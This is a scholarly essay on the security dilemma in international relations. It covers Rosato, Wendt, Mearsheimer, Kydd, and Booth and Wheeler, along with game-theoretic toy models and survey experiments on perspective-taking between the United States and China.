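In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015), Sebastian Rosato examined the evidence governments might use to judge one another's intentions and found all of it unreliable. He summarised his reasons in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), a brief for the journal *International Security*.

| Evidence | Rosato's objection |
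|---|---|
| **Plans for using force** | A handful of officials know them, want to keep them secret and can lie about them. |
| **A state's goals** | Scholars with access to the archives still dispute whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance. A state that wants only security may also plan to get it by eliminating a rival. |
| **Democracy** | Leaders can use their authority and their access to secret information to pursue the policy they prefer. |
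| **Arms cuts and defensive weapons** | Great powers rarely make deep cuts, which would leave them exposed. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, states could not tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. |
| **Membership of institutions** | Nobody can force powerful states to obey the rules they have made. |
| **Past conduct** | It is a guide only while the leader, the goals and the circumstances stay the same. |

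Both kinds of state also have reasons to mislead. An aggressor may act peacefully to lull its victims, and a peaceful state may act tough to deter predators. Rosato concludes that if China completes its rise, fierce competition between it and the United States is "virtually inevitable".

One of Rosato's weaker claims is that the League of Nations and the United Nations neither required members to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties for breaking the rules. This is wrong about the United Nations, whose Charter forbids the threat or use of force and lets the Security Council impose sanctions, although any permanent member can veto them. More importantly, Rosato shows only that each kind of evidence is inconclusive on its own, and governments can combine several weak signs. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, then sees three independent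 signs, each twice as likely to come from a peaceful state as from an aggressive one. The chance that the rival is peaceful rises to 8 in 9. The signs must be independent, though, and a government set on deceit would try to fake all of them at once.

In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato reconsiders pairs of states that other scholars describe as trusting, including Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906 and the United States and the Soviet Union between 1985 and 1990. He finds that they were acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and competed for security. If he is right, these cases also count against the claim that the dilemma is inevitable, because both rivalries faded while the uncertainty remained.

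Scholars still disagree about how to judge China's aims. In *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*, Rush Doshi, Andrea Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) debate an article that took Chinese government statements as evidence that China's aims had not changed. One criticism is that China has accepted more risk as its capabilities have grown, even if its aims are the same. This supports Copeland's advice to watch power as well as intentions, but it leaves open how a government should respond.

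### Possible attack and probable attack

Wendt had answered an earlier version of this argument. Mearsheimer derived competition from five assumptions: states live under anarchy, can attack one another, cannot be certain of others' intentions, want to survive and act rationally. In *Constructing International Politics*, Wendt (1995) accepted all five but denied that competition follows from them. He wrote that "possibility is not probability", a point he had already made against Waltz.

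Wendt also disagreed with Mearsheimer about where worst-case reasoning comes from. Mearsheimer treats it as the sensible response to anarchy, while Wendt thinks it comes from distrust that states have already learned. Extending his earlier comparison of British and Soviet missiles, Wendt notes that the United States finds five North Korean nuclear weapons more threatening than five hundred British ones. Americans cannot be certain of British intentions either, so uncertainty alone does not produce worst-case reasoning. The example is a weaker answer to Copeland, who is mainly concerned with rising states that might one day overtake their neighbours, because Britain does not pose that risk to the United States.

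In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), a survey of great-power competition since 1800, Mearsheimer still maintains that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete" (quoted in a summary of the article by the magazine India's World). He counts nine great-power wars between 1800 and 1945 but none between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and he attributes the difference to the number of great powers. Whatever the explanation, the amount of war varied greatly under the same anarchy.

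An exchange in *International Security* shows that the two sides now disagree about how much an unlikely war must affect states. In *War and International Politics* (2025), Mearsheimer called war the dominant feature of international life. Stacie Goddard, Paul MacDonald and colleagues replied in *Paradigms and Power* (2026) that Mearsheimer himself considers a war between today's great powers unlikely, so the fear of one need not affect all states in the same way. Mearsheimer answered that such a war would be so terrible, especially with nuclear weapons, that even a small chance of it must weigh heavily on governments. His case therefore rests more on how much harm a war would do than on how likely it is.

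The stag hunt can show how far that supports his conclusion. Suppose a ruinous war would lower a state's payoff by 100. Against a hostile rival, let the risk of such a war be 6 per cent for a state that has held back and 4 per cent for one that has armed, since armed rivals can also go to war by accident. Restraint is then worth 0 − 6 = −6 against a hostile rival, and arming is worth 2 − 4 = −2. Against a peaceful rival, restraint is still worth 4 and arming 3. If *p* is the chance that the rival is peaceful, restraint does at least as well as arming when 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) ≥ 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 4/5.

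The original threshold was 2/3, so Mearsheimer is right that a small chance of catastrophe should make governments more cautious. But the size of the catastrophe matters only to the extent that arming prevents it. The threshold would be 8/9 if arming removed the risk altogether, but it would return to 2/3 if arming left the risk at 6 per cent, however terrible the war. Always assuming the worst gives little guidance here, because the worst result of either policy is a ruinous war.

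According to Craig (2025), structural realism rests on the claim that, under anarchy, the major powers will someday go to war. Small risks accumulate. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one war in a century is about 63 per cent, and if it is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 10 per cent. War will eventually come in both cases if the risk never changes, but people living under the lower risk are much safer. Wendt's theory concerns what might move states from the higher risk to the lower one.

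In *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, Slenzok (2025) uses political economy to reach a similar verdict. He argues that Mearsheimer's assumptions about uncertainty, survival and rationality are either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions, depending on how one reads them. The calculation above illustrates how they can be too weak.

### What a signal has to cost

The argument so far takes a government's estimate of its rival as given. Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), used game theory to ask how a peaceful state could raise its rival's estimate of it. Verbal assurances are not enough, because an aggressor can give the same ones. The peaceful state needs to send a costly signal, a reassuring act that an aggressor would find too expensive or risky to imitate.

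In an example with made-up numbers, a government will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival is peaceful. It puts the chance at one half, so it would arm. Before it decides, the rival can make a gesture, such as withdrawing its tanks from the border. If the gesture persuades the government to hold back, a peaceful rival gets 4 from mutual restraint, while an aggressive one gets 5 by exploiting the government's trust. Either would get 2 from mutual arming, so being trusted is worth 2 to the peaceful rival and 3 to the aggressive one.

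To reassure, a gesture has to hurt an aggressor more than a peaceful state. If it merely wasted money, the aggressor would be willing to spend as much as the peaceful state would. Withdrawing tanks can work because the aggressor loses the means of its planned attack, while the peaceful state loses only some protection. Suppose the peaceful state loses 1 by withdrawing and the aggressor loses 4.

| | Rival makes the gesture and the government holds back | Rival makes no gesture and both arm |
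|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful rival** | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2 |
| **Aggressive rival** | 5 − 4 = 1 | 2 |

Only a peaceful rival does better by withdrawing its tanks than by keeping them, so a government that sees the withdrawal can conclude that its rival is peaceful.

The signal can still work even if some aggressors imitate it. Imagine 100 rivals, 50 peaceful and 50 aggressive. All of the peaceful ones make the gesture, and so do 25 of the aggressive ones, who lose little by making it. Of the 75 that make the gesture, 50 are peaceful, which gives the government the two-thirds confidence it needs. A government therefore does not need certainty to hold back, even if Rosato is right that certainty is out of reach.

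Charles Glaser, the defensive realist, adds that a state unsure of its rival has to weigh the risk of trusting an enemy against the risk of provoking a state that meant no harm. He argues that even a purely selfish state may find provocation more dangerous. Glaser and Kydd were among four scholars who replied to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2016).

Brandon Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, accepts that reassurance can work but argues that earlier models made it look too easy. One difficulty is that the gesture may be risky for peaceful states too, since a state that withdraws its tanks is also more exposed to other enemies. If that raises the peaceful rival's loss from 1 to 2 or more, the rival no longer gains overall by making the gesture, and the government learns nothing when the rival doesn't make it.

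Threats are often easier to make believable than promises of restraint. A leader who publicly vows to fight for a disputed territory will look weak if he backs down, but the vow does him no harm if he meant it. Promises of restraint rarely work the same way, because the public is less likely to punish a leader for turning out tougher than promised. Yoder cites experiments in which audiences punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all.

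Shifts in power also make it harder to tell peaceful states from aggressive ones. An aggressive state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to cooperate until it can get what it wants with less risk. In the small case, suppose that waiting raises the aggressor's eventual gain from 5 to 7. After giving up 4 to make the gesture, it keeps 3, which is more than the 2 it would get from mutual arming, so it will imitate the peaceful state. Yoder thinks this explains why American observers found China's intentions so hard to judge in the early 2000s. Even a China with incompatible aims would have had strong reasons to work with American-led institutions while its power was growing.

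Observers may also misjudge what an action is about. A rising state that contributes little to the international order may want to overturn it, or it may just be content to let a stronger state maintain it. Yoder argues that aggressive states exploit this ambiguity by presenting their uncooperative acts as being about issues that matter little to others.

These obstacles support much of what Copeland says. He is right that Wendt's account of gestures does not explain how a state should deal with a rival that has reason to fake friendliness. His objection also shows why trust is hardest to build between a rising power and a declining one. But it does not show that anarchy makes trust impossible, because the difficulty depends on how much a state must give up to signal its intentions and on how fast power is shifting, and both vary while anarchy stays the same.

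### When leaders are too sure

Jennifer Mitzen and Randall Schweller, in *Knowing the Unknown Unknowns* (2011), questioned whether uncertainty is the usual problem. They drew attention to misplaced certainty, in which leaders are confident without good grounds that they know a rival's intentions or capabilities, and stay confident when the evidence turns against them. Uncertain leaders have reasons to wait, look for more information and keep their options open, but leaders who are sure that the other side means to attack have much less reason to do so.

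Kydd's reasoning shows why such certainty is damaging. Suppose a government believes all 100 of its possible rivals are aggressive. If 25 of them withdraw their tanks, it will conclude that those 25 are aggressors with a clever plan. A costly signal can change a government's mind only if that government is unsure about its rival's intentions.

This is a problem for the advice to assume the worst. The advice begins as a precaution, but a government that follows it for years will build its forces, alliances and careers around the assumption, and may come to treat it as knowledge. Misplaced certainty can also make leaders too trusting, as it did the British leaders who believed Hitler's assurances in 1938. The argument therefore does not always favour reassurance, but it does undermine the idea that uncertainty alone drives states to war, since doubt about a rival's intentions can be a reason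 to hold back.

This helps Wendt less than it might seem because, on his own account, enemies who are sure of each other's hostility share an understanding that is especially hard to change. Mitzen and Schweller give another reason to expect settled rivalries to last, even when neither side has aggressive plans.

### Does belonging to a group breed rivalry?

Copeland and Rosato base their arguments on what states cannot know. In *Anarchy and Identity* (1995), Jonathan Mercer argued instead that the way people form identities leads to competition. He relied on social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel developed partly from experiments he and his colleagues published in 1971.

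Tajfel's team asked schoolboys aged 14 and 15 in Bristol to estimate the number of dots on a screen. The experimenters told each boy that he belonged with those who guessed too high or too low, but they had assigned the groups at random. In a second experiment, they claimed to sort the boys by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then worked alone, dividing small sums of money between two other boys known to him only by a code number and a group label. He could not give money to himself, and the groups had no past quarrel and never met as groups.

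Most boys gave more to members of their own group. Some choices tested whether they cared more about how much their group received or about staying ahead of the other group. On one scale, a boy could give a member of his own group 7 points and an outsider 1, give each of them 13, or give his own group's member 19 and the outsider 25. The last option gave his own group the most, but the boys' choices leaned towards the first, which kept their group ahead.

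In the terms of the previous section, this amounts to a negative weight on the other side's payoff. A boy who chooses 7 and 1 gives up 12 points for his own group to deprive the other of 24, which makes sense only if his weight is −1/2 or lower. A weight below −1/4 was enough to turn that section's stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. On average, though, the boys stopped well short of the extreme choice of 7 and 1.

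Mercer concluded that dividing people into groups is enough to make them compete for relative standing. If so, states would tend towards self-help even before they first interacted. People who learned to identify with a larger group would only shift their rivalry to those outside it. Europeans who came to feel more European, for example, might compete harder with everyone else.

The experiments measured how boys shared out rewards, whereas a security dilemma is about the fear of harm, so the results are limited here, though striking given how little the groups meant. In *Categorization Is Not Enough* (1992), Amélie Mummendey and colleagues asked people to distribute something unpleasant instead of money. Group membership alone no longer produced a clear bias, although bias returned under some conditions, such as when a group had low status or was in the minority. This supports Wendt's reply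 that favouring one's own group differs from attacking another.

Mercer refutes one part of Wendt's original argument, the claim that ego and alter would meet as neutral parties with no leaning towards self-help. Wendt largely conceded this point in 1999. But group loyalty is not enough to produce a security dilemma. Norwegians and Swedes belong to different national groups, yet their governments do not prepare for war with each other. Mercer's evidence suggests that early rivalry is more likely and identification with outsiders harder, but it does not show that either outcome is fixed.

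### Is Wendt's slogan trivial?

Davide Fiammenghi made a more sweeping charge in *"Anarchy is what states make of it": true in a trivial sense; otherwise, wrong* (2018). He argues that the slogan is trivially true if it means only that states' identities can change and that international politics is a social activity. On his reading, Waltz knew both. But Fiammenghi thinks Wendt is wrong to make the more ambitious claim that all the states in a system share a set of norms for long periods, and that these norms, rather than anarchy, explain whether they fight.

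He accuses Wendt of getting from one claim to the other by using "culture" in two senses. Enemies share a culture in the thin sense that each understands what the other is doing, but that doesn't mean they accept the same norms. In May 1940, Belgium and Germany both knew that they were enemies, so Wendt's scheme places them in the same Hobbesian culture. But Belgium was defending itself and did not want to destroy anyone.

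Fiammenghi then compares the three cultures with European history. Wendt dates the Lockean culture of limited rivalry from 1648. The wars of Louis XIV, the partitions of Poland, the Napoleonic Wars and two world wars all came later. Wendt treats Napoleon and Hitler as temporary regressions. Fiammenghi replies that the regressions were temporary only because others defeated both men, and that Hitler would probably have won without American intervention.

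He also offers another explanation for the friendship among West European states after 1945. The friendship began soon after the Allies had occupied Germany, while the United States dominated the region. American protection may have removed much of the anarchy that would otherwise have kept these states apart. Since protection and friendship began at about the same time, we cannot tell from the European case alone how much each contributed.

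These criticisms seriously weaken the three cultures as a description of Europe since 1648, but they do less damage to Wendt's 1992 claim that anarchy by itself does not force states into self-help. Fiammenghi restates Waltz's view as the claim that the system remains competitive unless all or almost all states become permanently peaceful. If so, rivalry comes from anarchy together with the presence of states willing to use force, which is close to Wendt's own starting point that anarchy is only a permissive cause of war. Mearsheimer still writes that states have no choice, so Wendt's supposedly trivial claim is not trivial to him.

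Waltz argues that states can relax only if nearly all the others are permanently peaceful, whereas Wendt argues that they need only enough mutual trust to resist a predator together, as the coalition against Iraq did in the 1991 Gulf War. That coalition faced a much weaker opponent, so its success is weak evidence that states could resist a predatory great power. Wendt conceded part of this point in a 2003 article, arguing that the system would remain prone to instability until a world state could hold great powers accountable for violence. This weakens his earlier claim that friendship could be stable under anarchy, but his argument concerns what a rogue great power might do and does not imply that all the other states must be rivals.

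## What choices does a security dilemma leave to leaders, and can they see the other side's fear?

Leaders act under anarchy and uncertainty, but these conditions do not settle what they should decide. Booth and Wheeler put those decisions at the centre of the security dilemma, whereas Herz's vicious circle left leaders much less to decide. Booth and Wheeler take "dilemma" literally, as a forced choice between two serious alternatives that are usually both unwelcome. In their account, leaders face two such choices, first about what another state's military moves mean and then about how to respond.

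### Interpretation and response

The **dilemma of interpretation** arises when a government sees another state building up its forces or changing its military posture. Without certain knowledge of the other state's motives, intentions and capabilities, the government has to decide whether that state only wants to protect itself in an uncertain world or wants to change the existing order to its advantage.

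The **dilemma of response** follows once a government has formed a view of its rival's intentions. It can try to deter the rival by signalling, in words and deeds, that it will react in kind, or it can try to reassure it. Confronting a neighbour that meant no harm may create hostility neither side wanted, while trusting one that did mean harm exposes the government to coercion. Interpretation and response overlap in practice. Booth and Wheeler point out that a rational government keeps revising its interpretation, and that ministers who disagree about what a rival wants find it harder to agree on what to do.

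One of the two sources of the dilemma of interpretation is the ambiguity of weapons. A shield looks defensive, but it can also help a soldier with a sword to attack. Booth and Wheeler apply this to the missile defences that George W. Bush's administration planned in the early 2000s. The administration said they would protect the United States against a few missiles from Iran or North Korea. Critics, including Russian and Chinese planners, feared that the United States might one day combine them with its own nuclear missiles in a disarming first strike.

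Suppose two states have 100 nuclear warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 10. If the rival launches everything, 90 warheads get through and the shield is almost useless. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 90 of the rival's warheads on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 10. Even an engineer who knew everything about the interceptors could not tell whether the owner meant to use them against a rival's first strike or against retaliation for its own.

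The ambiguity has limits. A rival with 2,000 warheads would still have 200 after a strike that destroyed nine-tenths of them, and 190 of those would get past the same shield. Booth and Wheeler expect strategists to reply "unanimously" that the line between offensive and defensive weapons has no practical meaning. That goes further than Jervis, who thought that practical people could recognise the clear cases. The warhead example supports Jervis, because the threat a shield poses depends partly on quantities that both sides can estimate.

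The other source is what philosophers call the problem of other minds. The leaders of one state can never fully know what another's leaders think. They can often gain some understanding, and even empathy, but national security planners want a great deal of confidence before they rely on it, since a mistake may end in defeat and foreign occupation. Planners also apply a double standard, treating their own country's peaceful motives as a fact and a rival's as something that might change.

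Booth and Wheeler do not extend the security dilemma to every danger, because both sources concern what somebody intends. A pandemic, for example, has no intentions for a government to misread, even though it may kill more people than a war.

### When the dilemma ends

Booth and Wheeler say that a government faces a **strategic challenge**, rather than a security dilemma, once it decides that another state is a definite threat. Its leaders may still have hard decisions about money, allies and timing, but they no longer treat reassurance as a serious alternative.

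Charles Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, whereas a government facing an insecure state has to reckon with the security dilemma. He classifies cases by what the other state is like, while Booth and Wheeler classify them by what the government has concluded about it. The two methods give the same answer only when the government has judged correctly.

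Suppose two states want only safety, but each has firmly concluded that the other is an aggressor. Oddly, under Booth and Wheeler's scheme, neither government is in a dilemma any more, because each believes it faces a strategic challenge. Yet this is how two peaceful states come to ruin each other's security. Their error is the misplaced certainty that Mitzen and Schweller described.

Booth and Wheeler use the term **security paradox** for an outcome in which two or more actors try only to improve their own security, but their words or actions raise tension between them and leave all of them less secure. They complain that many writers confuse this with the security dilemma. The usual definition of the dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safe make others less safe, does conflate the two. In Booth and Wheeler's terms, the dilemma is a predicament, and the paradox is one possible result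 of handling it badly.

Booth and Wheeler argue that uncertainty is permanent but need not lead to the security paradox. A government may interpret its rival correctly, or remain unsure and still choose a response that does not frighten a peaceful neighbour.

### Britain and Germany in the mid-1930s

Booth and Wheeler use British policy towards the new Nazi government in Germany to illustrate both choices together. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles had limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having an air force. In March 1935 Hitler's government announced that it had an air force and would bring back conscription.

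The British government had to interpret German rearmament. Germany had been nearly disarmed among armed neighbours for fifteen years, so even a German government with limited aims might have wanted to rearm. Hitler said in public that he wanted peace and equal treatment, but he had written in *Mein Kampf* that Germany should conquer land in the east. The British could not infer Germany's aims from the size of its army, because an army large enough to hold off France and Poland together would also be large enough to attack either of them alone.

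The government then had to either confront German military power or accept Germany's new military status to reassure it about its place in Europe. Confrontation risked provoking a nationalism that the "humiliation" of Versailles had already inflamed. Reassurance risked giving German rearmament a head start if an arms race developed.

| | Germany wants safety and equal status | Germany means to expand |
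|---|---|---|
| **Britain reassures** | Tension eases | Misplaced trust: Germany gains a lead in arms and can coerce its neighbours |
| **Britain confronts** | Misplaced suspicion: Britain strengthens German nationalism and helps to create an enemy | Britain meets the danger while Germany is still fairly weak |

A government that could be wrong either way can compare the harm each error would do. Let *p* be the chance that Germany wants only safety and equal status, *S* the harm from misplaced suspicion and *T* the harm from misplaced trust. Confrontation has an expected harm of *pS*, and reassurance has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*T*. Reassurance is at least as good as confrontation when *pS* ≥ (1 − *p*)*T*, which means *p* ≥ *T*/(*S* + *T*). If misplaced trust does twice as much harm as misplaced suspicion, *p* must be at least two-thirds, the same threshold as in the original stag hunt.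 If it does four times as much harm, *p* must be at least 80 per cent.

While Germany was still weak, Britain and France could have recovered from a mistaken concession. Each year of German rearmament made such a mistake more dangerous and so raised *T*, the confidence the government needed to go on reassuring Germany. Waiting would have made sense only if the government learned about German aims faster than Germany grew stronger.

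Britain did some of both. In March 1935 the government published plans to increase its forces, and in June it signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet with 35 per cent of British tonnage, far more than Versailles permitted. The dilemma of response is therefore less of an either/or choice than Booth and Wheeler's definition suggests. A state can strengthen its defences and offer terms at the same time, although the new weapons may make the terms look insincere, and the terms may make the government look unwilling to use the weapons.

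Confrontation would also have taught Britain less about Germany than one might expect, because a frightened Germany and an aggressive one could both have responded by arming faster. Concessions revealed more but did terrible harm. The Munich agreement of 1938 gave Hitler the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. When he occupied Prague in March 1939, he could no longer claim that he only wanted to unite Germans. Within weeks the British government, which now saw Germany as a strategic challenge, had promised to support Poland.

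We now know that Germany was expansionist in the mid-1930s, so Britain and Germany were not in a security paradox. Booth and Wheeler can still say that Britain faced a security dilemma, because its government did not know this at the time. Shiping Tang would not call it a security dilemma, because his narrower definition requires that neither side intends aggression.

### Fatalists, mitigators and transcenders

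Leaders often have to decide quickly and with little information. Booth and Wheeler think that general beliefs about how the world works then fill the gaps, and they divide these beliefs into three "logics". Their example of the space rivalry between China and the United States helps show how each logic would guide a government. Early in 2007 China launched an anti-satellite weapon. American officials were already unsure of China's intentions in space, and the launch did not reassure them, though China could easily have justified it as a response to American plans. Many space technologies have both peaceful and military uses, so official statements could not resolve the doubt.

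According to **fatalist logic**, nobody can escape security competition, because human nature and anarchy make conflict permanent. States cooperate only when it serves their immediate interest. Booth and Wheeler regard Mearsheimer's offensive realism as the purest modern version. Since neither China nor the United States can prove that its satellites and rockets are harmless, a fatalist in either government would treat everything the other puts into orbit as a potential weapon.

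In **mitigator logic**, states can dampen the competition for a time but cannot abolish it. One version relies on what Jervis called security regimes, in which states hold back because they believe others will too. Another comes from the English School, whose scholars argue that states without a common government can still form a society, with law, diplomacy and shared expectations such as openness about military activity. In the 1980s advocates of "common security" argued that a state should seek security with its rival instead of against it, which requires each side to understand something of what the other fears. In space, a mitigator would seek rules on testing and ways for each side to see what the other has launched.

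**Transcender logic** is the view that human societies make themselves and could become something else, despite the powerful structures they inherit. Its supporters range from believers in world government to anarchists who want no governments. They agree that the present system came about through history and was not inevitable. Wendt's claim that states made self-help through their own conduct fits best here, although his later doubts about great powers bring him closer to the mitigators. A transcender would welcome rules for space but would also ask how the two countries could stop seeing each other's satellites as targets.

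In each case, leaders hold the belief before they see the evidence. A fatalist and a mitigator can agree on every technical detail of a launch, yet the fatalist takes it as proof of hostility and the mitigator as a reason to talk. A thorough fatalist hardly has a dilemma of interpretation, because he already assumes that every possible rival is hostile. This assumption saves a busy government time, but Booth and Wheeler warn, as Wendt did, that it makes insecurity self-fulfilling.

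Booth and Wheeler acknowledge weaknesses in each position. Offensive realism may bring some safety in the short term, especially to the strongest states, but it keeps the old system of war going with ever more dangerous weapons. Security regimes that rest on self-interest alone contain what Jervis called "the seeds of their own destruction". Transcenders tend to blame all insecurity on one cause, such as capitalism, patriarchy or anarchy, and then quarrel over which it is. Booth and Wheeler's own approach falls between the last two positions. They want to build confidence between rivals and, where possible, security communities like the one in Western Europe.

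Booth and Wheeler say that states in that region have not finally escaped the security dilemma but have "effectively" transcended it. Both claims can be true if these states are still uncertain about each other's policies but do not fear attack. A French minister may be unsure what Germany will do about a budget or a trade rule, but does not wonder whether Germany will invade. Booth and Wheeler compare uncertainty to a house with many rooms, some of them much safer to live in than others.

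### Butterfield, Herz and the fear of others

The hopes of mitigators, and even more those of transcenders, depend on whether leaders can recognise a rival's fear. Booth and Wheeler call this ability **security dilemma sensibility**, which they define as an actor's intention and capacity to perceive the motives behind others' military conduct and to respond to the possible complexity of their intentions. It includes understanding that fear may be driving the other side and, above all, that one's own actions may have caused that fear.

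Butterfield, who called the condition "Hobbesian fear", doubted that leaders could ever recognise the other side's fear. Herz disagreed. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place*, Wheeler's article about Herz, explains that he believed two adversaries could come to see that seemingly hostile behaviour was a defensive reaction to their own actions. Herz therefore saw knowledge of the security dilemma as part of the remedy, and thought it critical if the superpowers were to moderate their rivalry and survive the nuclear age.

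Butterfield did trust historians to understand such conflicts long afterwards. Booth and Wheeler reply that historians still disagree even then. Their reply does little to support Herz, because if scholars with plenty of time and open archives cannot agree on who feared what, a minister in a crisis will find it even harder to tell.

But a minister does not need to understand a rival's thinking fully. It may be enough to realise that a peaceful state could have done the same thing. Suppose there are 100 possible rivals, 75 peaceful and 25 aggressive, and a government will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival is peaceful. The government runs naval exercises near the rival's coast, and the rival moves missiles there. Of the 25 aggressive states, 20 would do this.

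Two governments can start with the same opinion of a rival, see it move the same missiles, and respond differently. A government that cannot imagine itself as frightening might assume that only 15 of the 75 peaceful states would move missiles. It expects 35 states in all to move them, so its confidence that the rival is peaceful falls from 75 per cent to 43 per cent, and it arms. A government that recognises how its exercises look to the rival might expect 45 of the peaceful states to move missiles, out of 65 in all. Its confidence falls only to 69 per cent, and it still holds back.

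In this example, sensibility keeps a government from reading too much into an alarming move but gives it no new reason for trust. To become more confident than it was at the start, the government would need other evidence, such as a costly signal.

Sensibility may also mislead. If only 15 of the peaceful states would really have moved their missiles, the more sympathetic government's sympathy has led it to trust a rival that is probably aggressive. Hitler benefited greatly from foreigners who understood why Germans resented Versailles. Booth and Wheeler could answer that real sensibility includes noticing when fear is not the motive, since they define it as a capacity to perceive motives. But that definition comes close to requiring that leaders be right, which is of little use to leaders who try their best and cannot tell whether they have succeeded.

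Herz was more cautious than his quarrel with Butterfield makes him seem. An essay on the scholars' blog Duck of Minerva describes him as deeply aware of the limits of knowledge and interprets the security dilemma as a "logic of self-limitation". Wheeler adds that after the Cold War Herz grew increasingly disillusioned about whether the United States could act to ease the dilemma. The best-known evidence for his earlier hope comes from the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev came to understand that Soviet forces frightened the West. Gorbachev's example refutes the claim that nobody can enter into another's fear, but it doesn't show that such leaders are common.

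Van Jackson, a former Pentagon official, has tried to turn security dilemma sensibility into an official routine. In *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, published by Duck of Minerva, he proposes that American officials ask how each step they take feeds China's distorted view of American intentions. When China does something unwelcome, they should ask how far it is responding to the United States. He also reminds admirers of the deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling that Schelling wanted an adversary to believe it could live in peace if it did not challenge the threat. On that view, a deterrent threat needs to come with an assurance.

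Jackson is not confident that fear explains everything. In *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's version of his essay, he worries that the United States and China may both no longer have defensive intentions. His questions are still useful in that case because they can help officials find out whether China reacts to American restraint, though the answers may not be reassuring.

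### What happens when people try

In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested whether perspective-taking, the deliberate effort to see a situation as someone else sees it, weakens the suspicions that feed a spiral. They ran parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. In both countries, as the theory predicts, respondents saw their own side's conduct as defensive and did not realise how it looked to the other side. This pattern was especially strong among Chinese respondents.

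Perspective-taking changed which policies people supported, but often towards escalation. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, which summarises Quek's work, adds that perspective-taking can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identities and goals. The effect also depended on what respondents already believed about the adversary, so after seeing the same action, some became more willing to escalate and others less.

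This makes sense if people build the other side's point of view out of their own opinions. When Americans who believe that China wants to drive the United States out of Asia try to think like a Chinese leader, they will imagine a leader with that plan, and the threat will become more vivid. *Putting Things in Perspective*, a working paper by Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, reports three experiments that fit this explanation. Perspective-taking made hawks more hawkish and doves more dovish, apparently because people did not move far enough from their own starting beliefs.

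People can also try to understand someone and fail. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, tested this with 839 participants in the United States. She asked half of them why they found either climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and they answered by rating nine kinds of possible harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, and ten emotions. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. She counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people plausibly gave, and compared the results with 500 sets of random answers.

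On average, the guessers did better than chance, but only because of those who shared the belief that the issue was dangerous. Guesses from those who did not share it fell within the plausible range less often than random answers would have. Their wrong guesses were still closer to the truth than random ones, which suggests that they were trying but misunderstood the people they had in mind. Sharing the sense of danger mattered more than sharing a party or an ideology. Asking people to think about emotions first did not significantly help.

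A government that has to understand why a neighbour fears its navy usually does not think the navy is dangerous, a problem Butterfield would have recognised. It is therefore in the same position as the less successful guessers in Landau-Wells's study. Many of her participants failed even though they had no enemy to deceive them and nothing to lose. But unlike diplomats, they could not question the people they were guessing about or correct their first impressions over several years.

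Bell and Quek (2025) tested Herz's belief in the value of knowing about the dilemma more directly. For *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, they surveyed people in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the dilemma works in both directions. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. This is discouraging for Jervis as well as Herz, although a short survey prompt is a weak substitute for an arms agreement or years of dealing with the other side.

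Other experiments have had more encouraging results. In *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans about a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Some respondents considered a Chinese or Indian leader's view before giving their own. This increased support for international agreements, but party loyalty undercut the effect. A treaty is already an offer to cooperate, so respondents did not have to look for a peaceful motive behind an alarming military move.

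*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint on the South China Sea dispute that had not been peer-reviewed, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. However, changes in how people perceived the security dilemma explained little of the reduction, and nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. Because findings disagree, they don't justify claiming that perspective-taking usually makes things worse. The peer-reviewed work better supports the narrower conclusion that its effect depends on what people already believe and feel threatened by. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, warns security practitioners about the risks of using perspective-taking to correct misperception.

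### From the public to the leaders

Surveys of ordinary citizens cannot show what a president or general secretary would do. Leaders have secret intelligence, expert staff and sometimes long personal experience of their opponents. They also bear responsibility for the result, which survey respondents do not. Surveys are better at showing whether a way of thinking exists among people at all. That is relevant to Butterfield's theory, which is about human beings in general and would be hard to defend if the bias appeared in only one country or not at all.

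In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary citizens and found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Many differences in their political attitudes came from the kinds of people who join elites, not from elites' expertise. These results make it reasonable to suspect that perspective-taking could backfire among officials too, but they don't prove it, since the pairs cover many other kinds of decision.

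Leaders also make decisions with advisers, who may not correct an individual's biases. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), Kertzer and three colleagues used three large group experiments to study biases such as rejecting a proposal because an opponent made it and seeing deliberate intent where there may be none. Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals, whether or not the group had a leader. In a later experiment, groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and new information changed their minds less. If cabinets behave the same way, a rival's conciliatory gesture will have to overcome a stronger first impression than it would among individuals surveyed alone.

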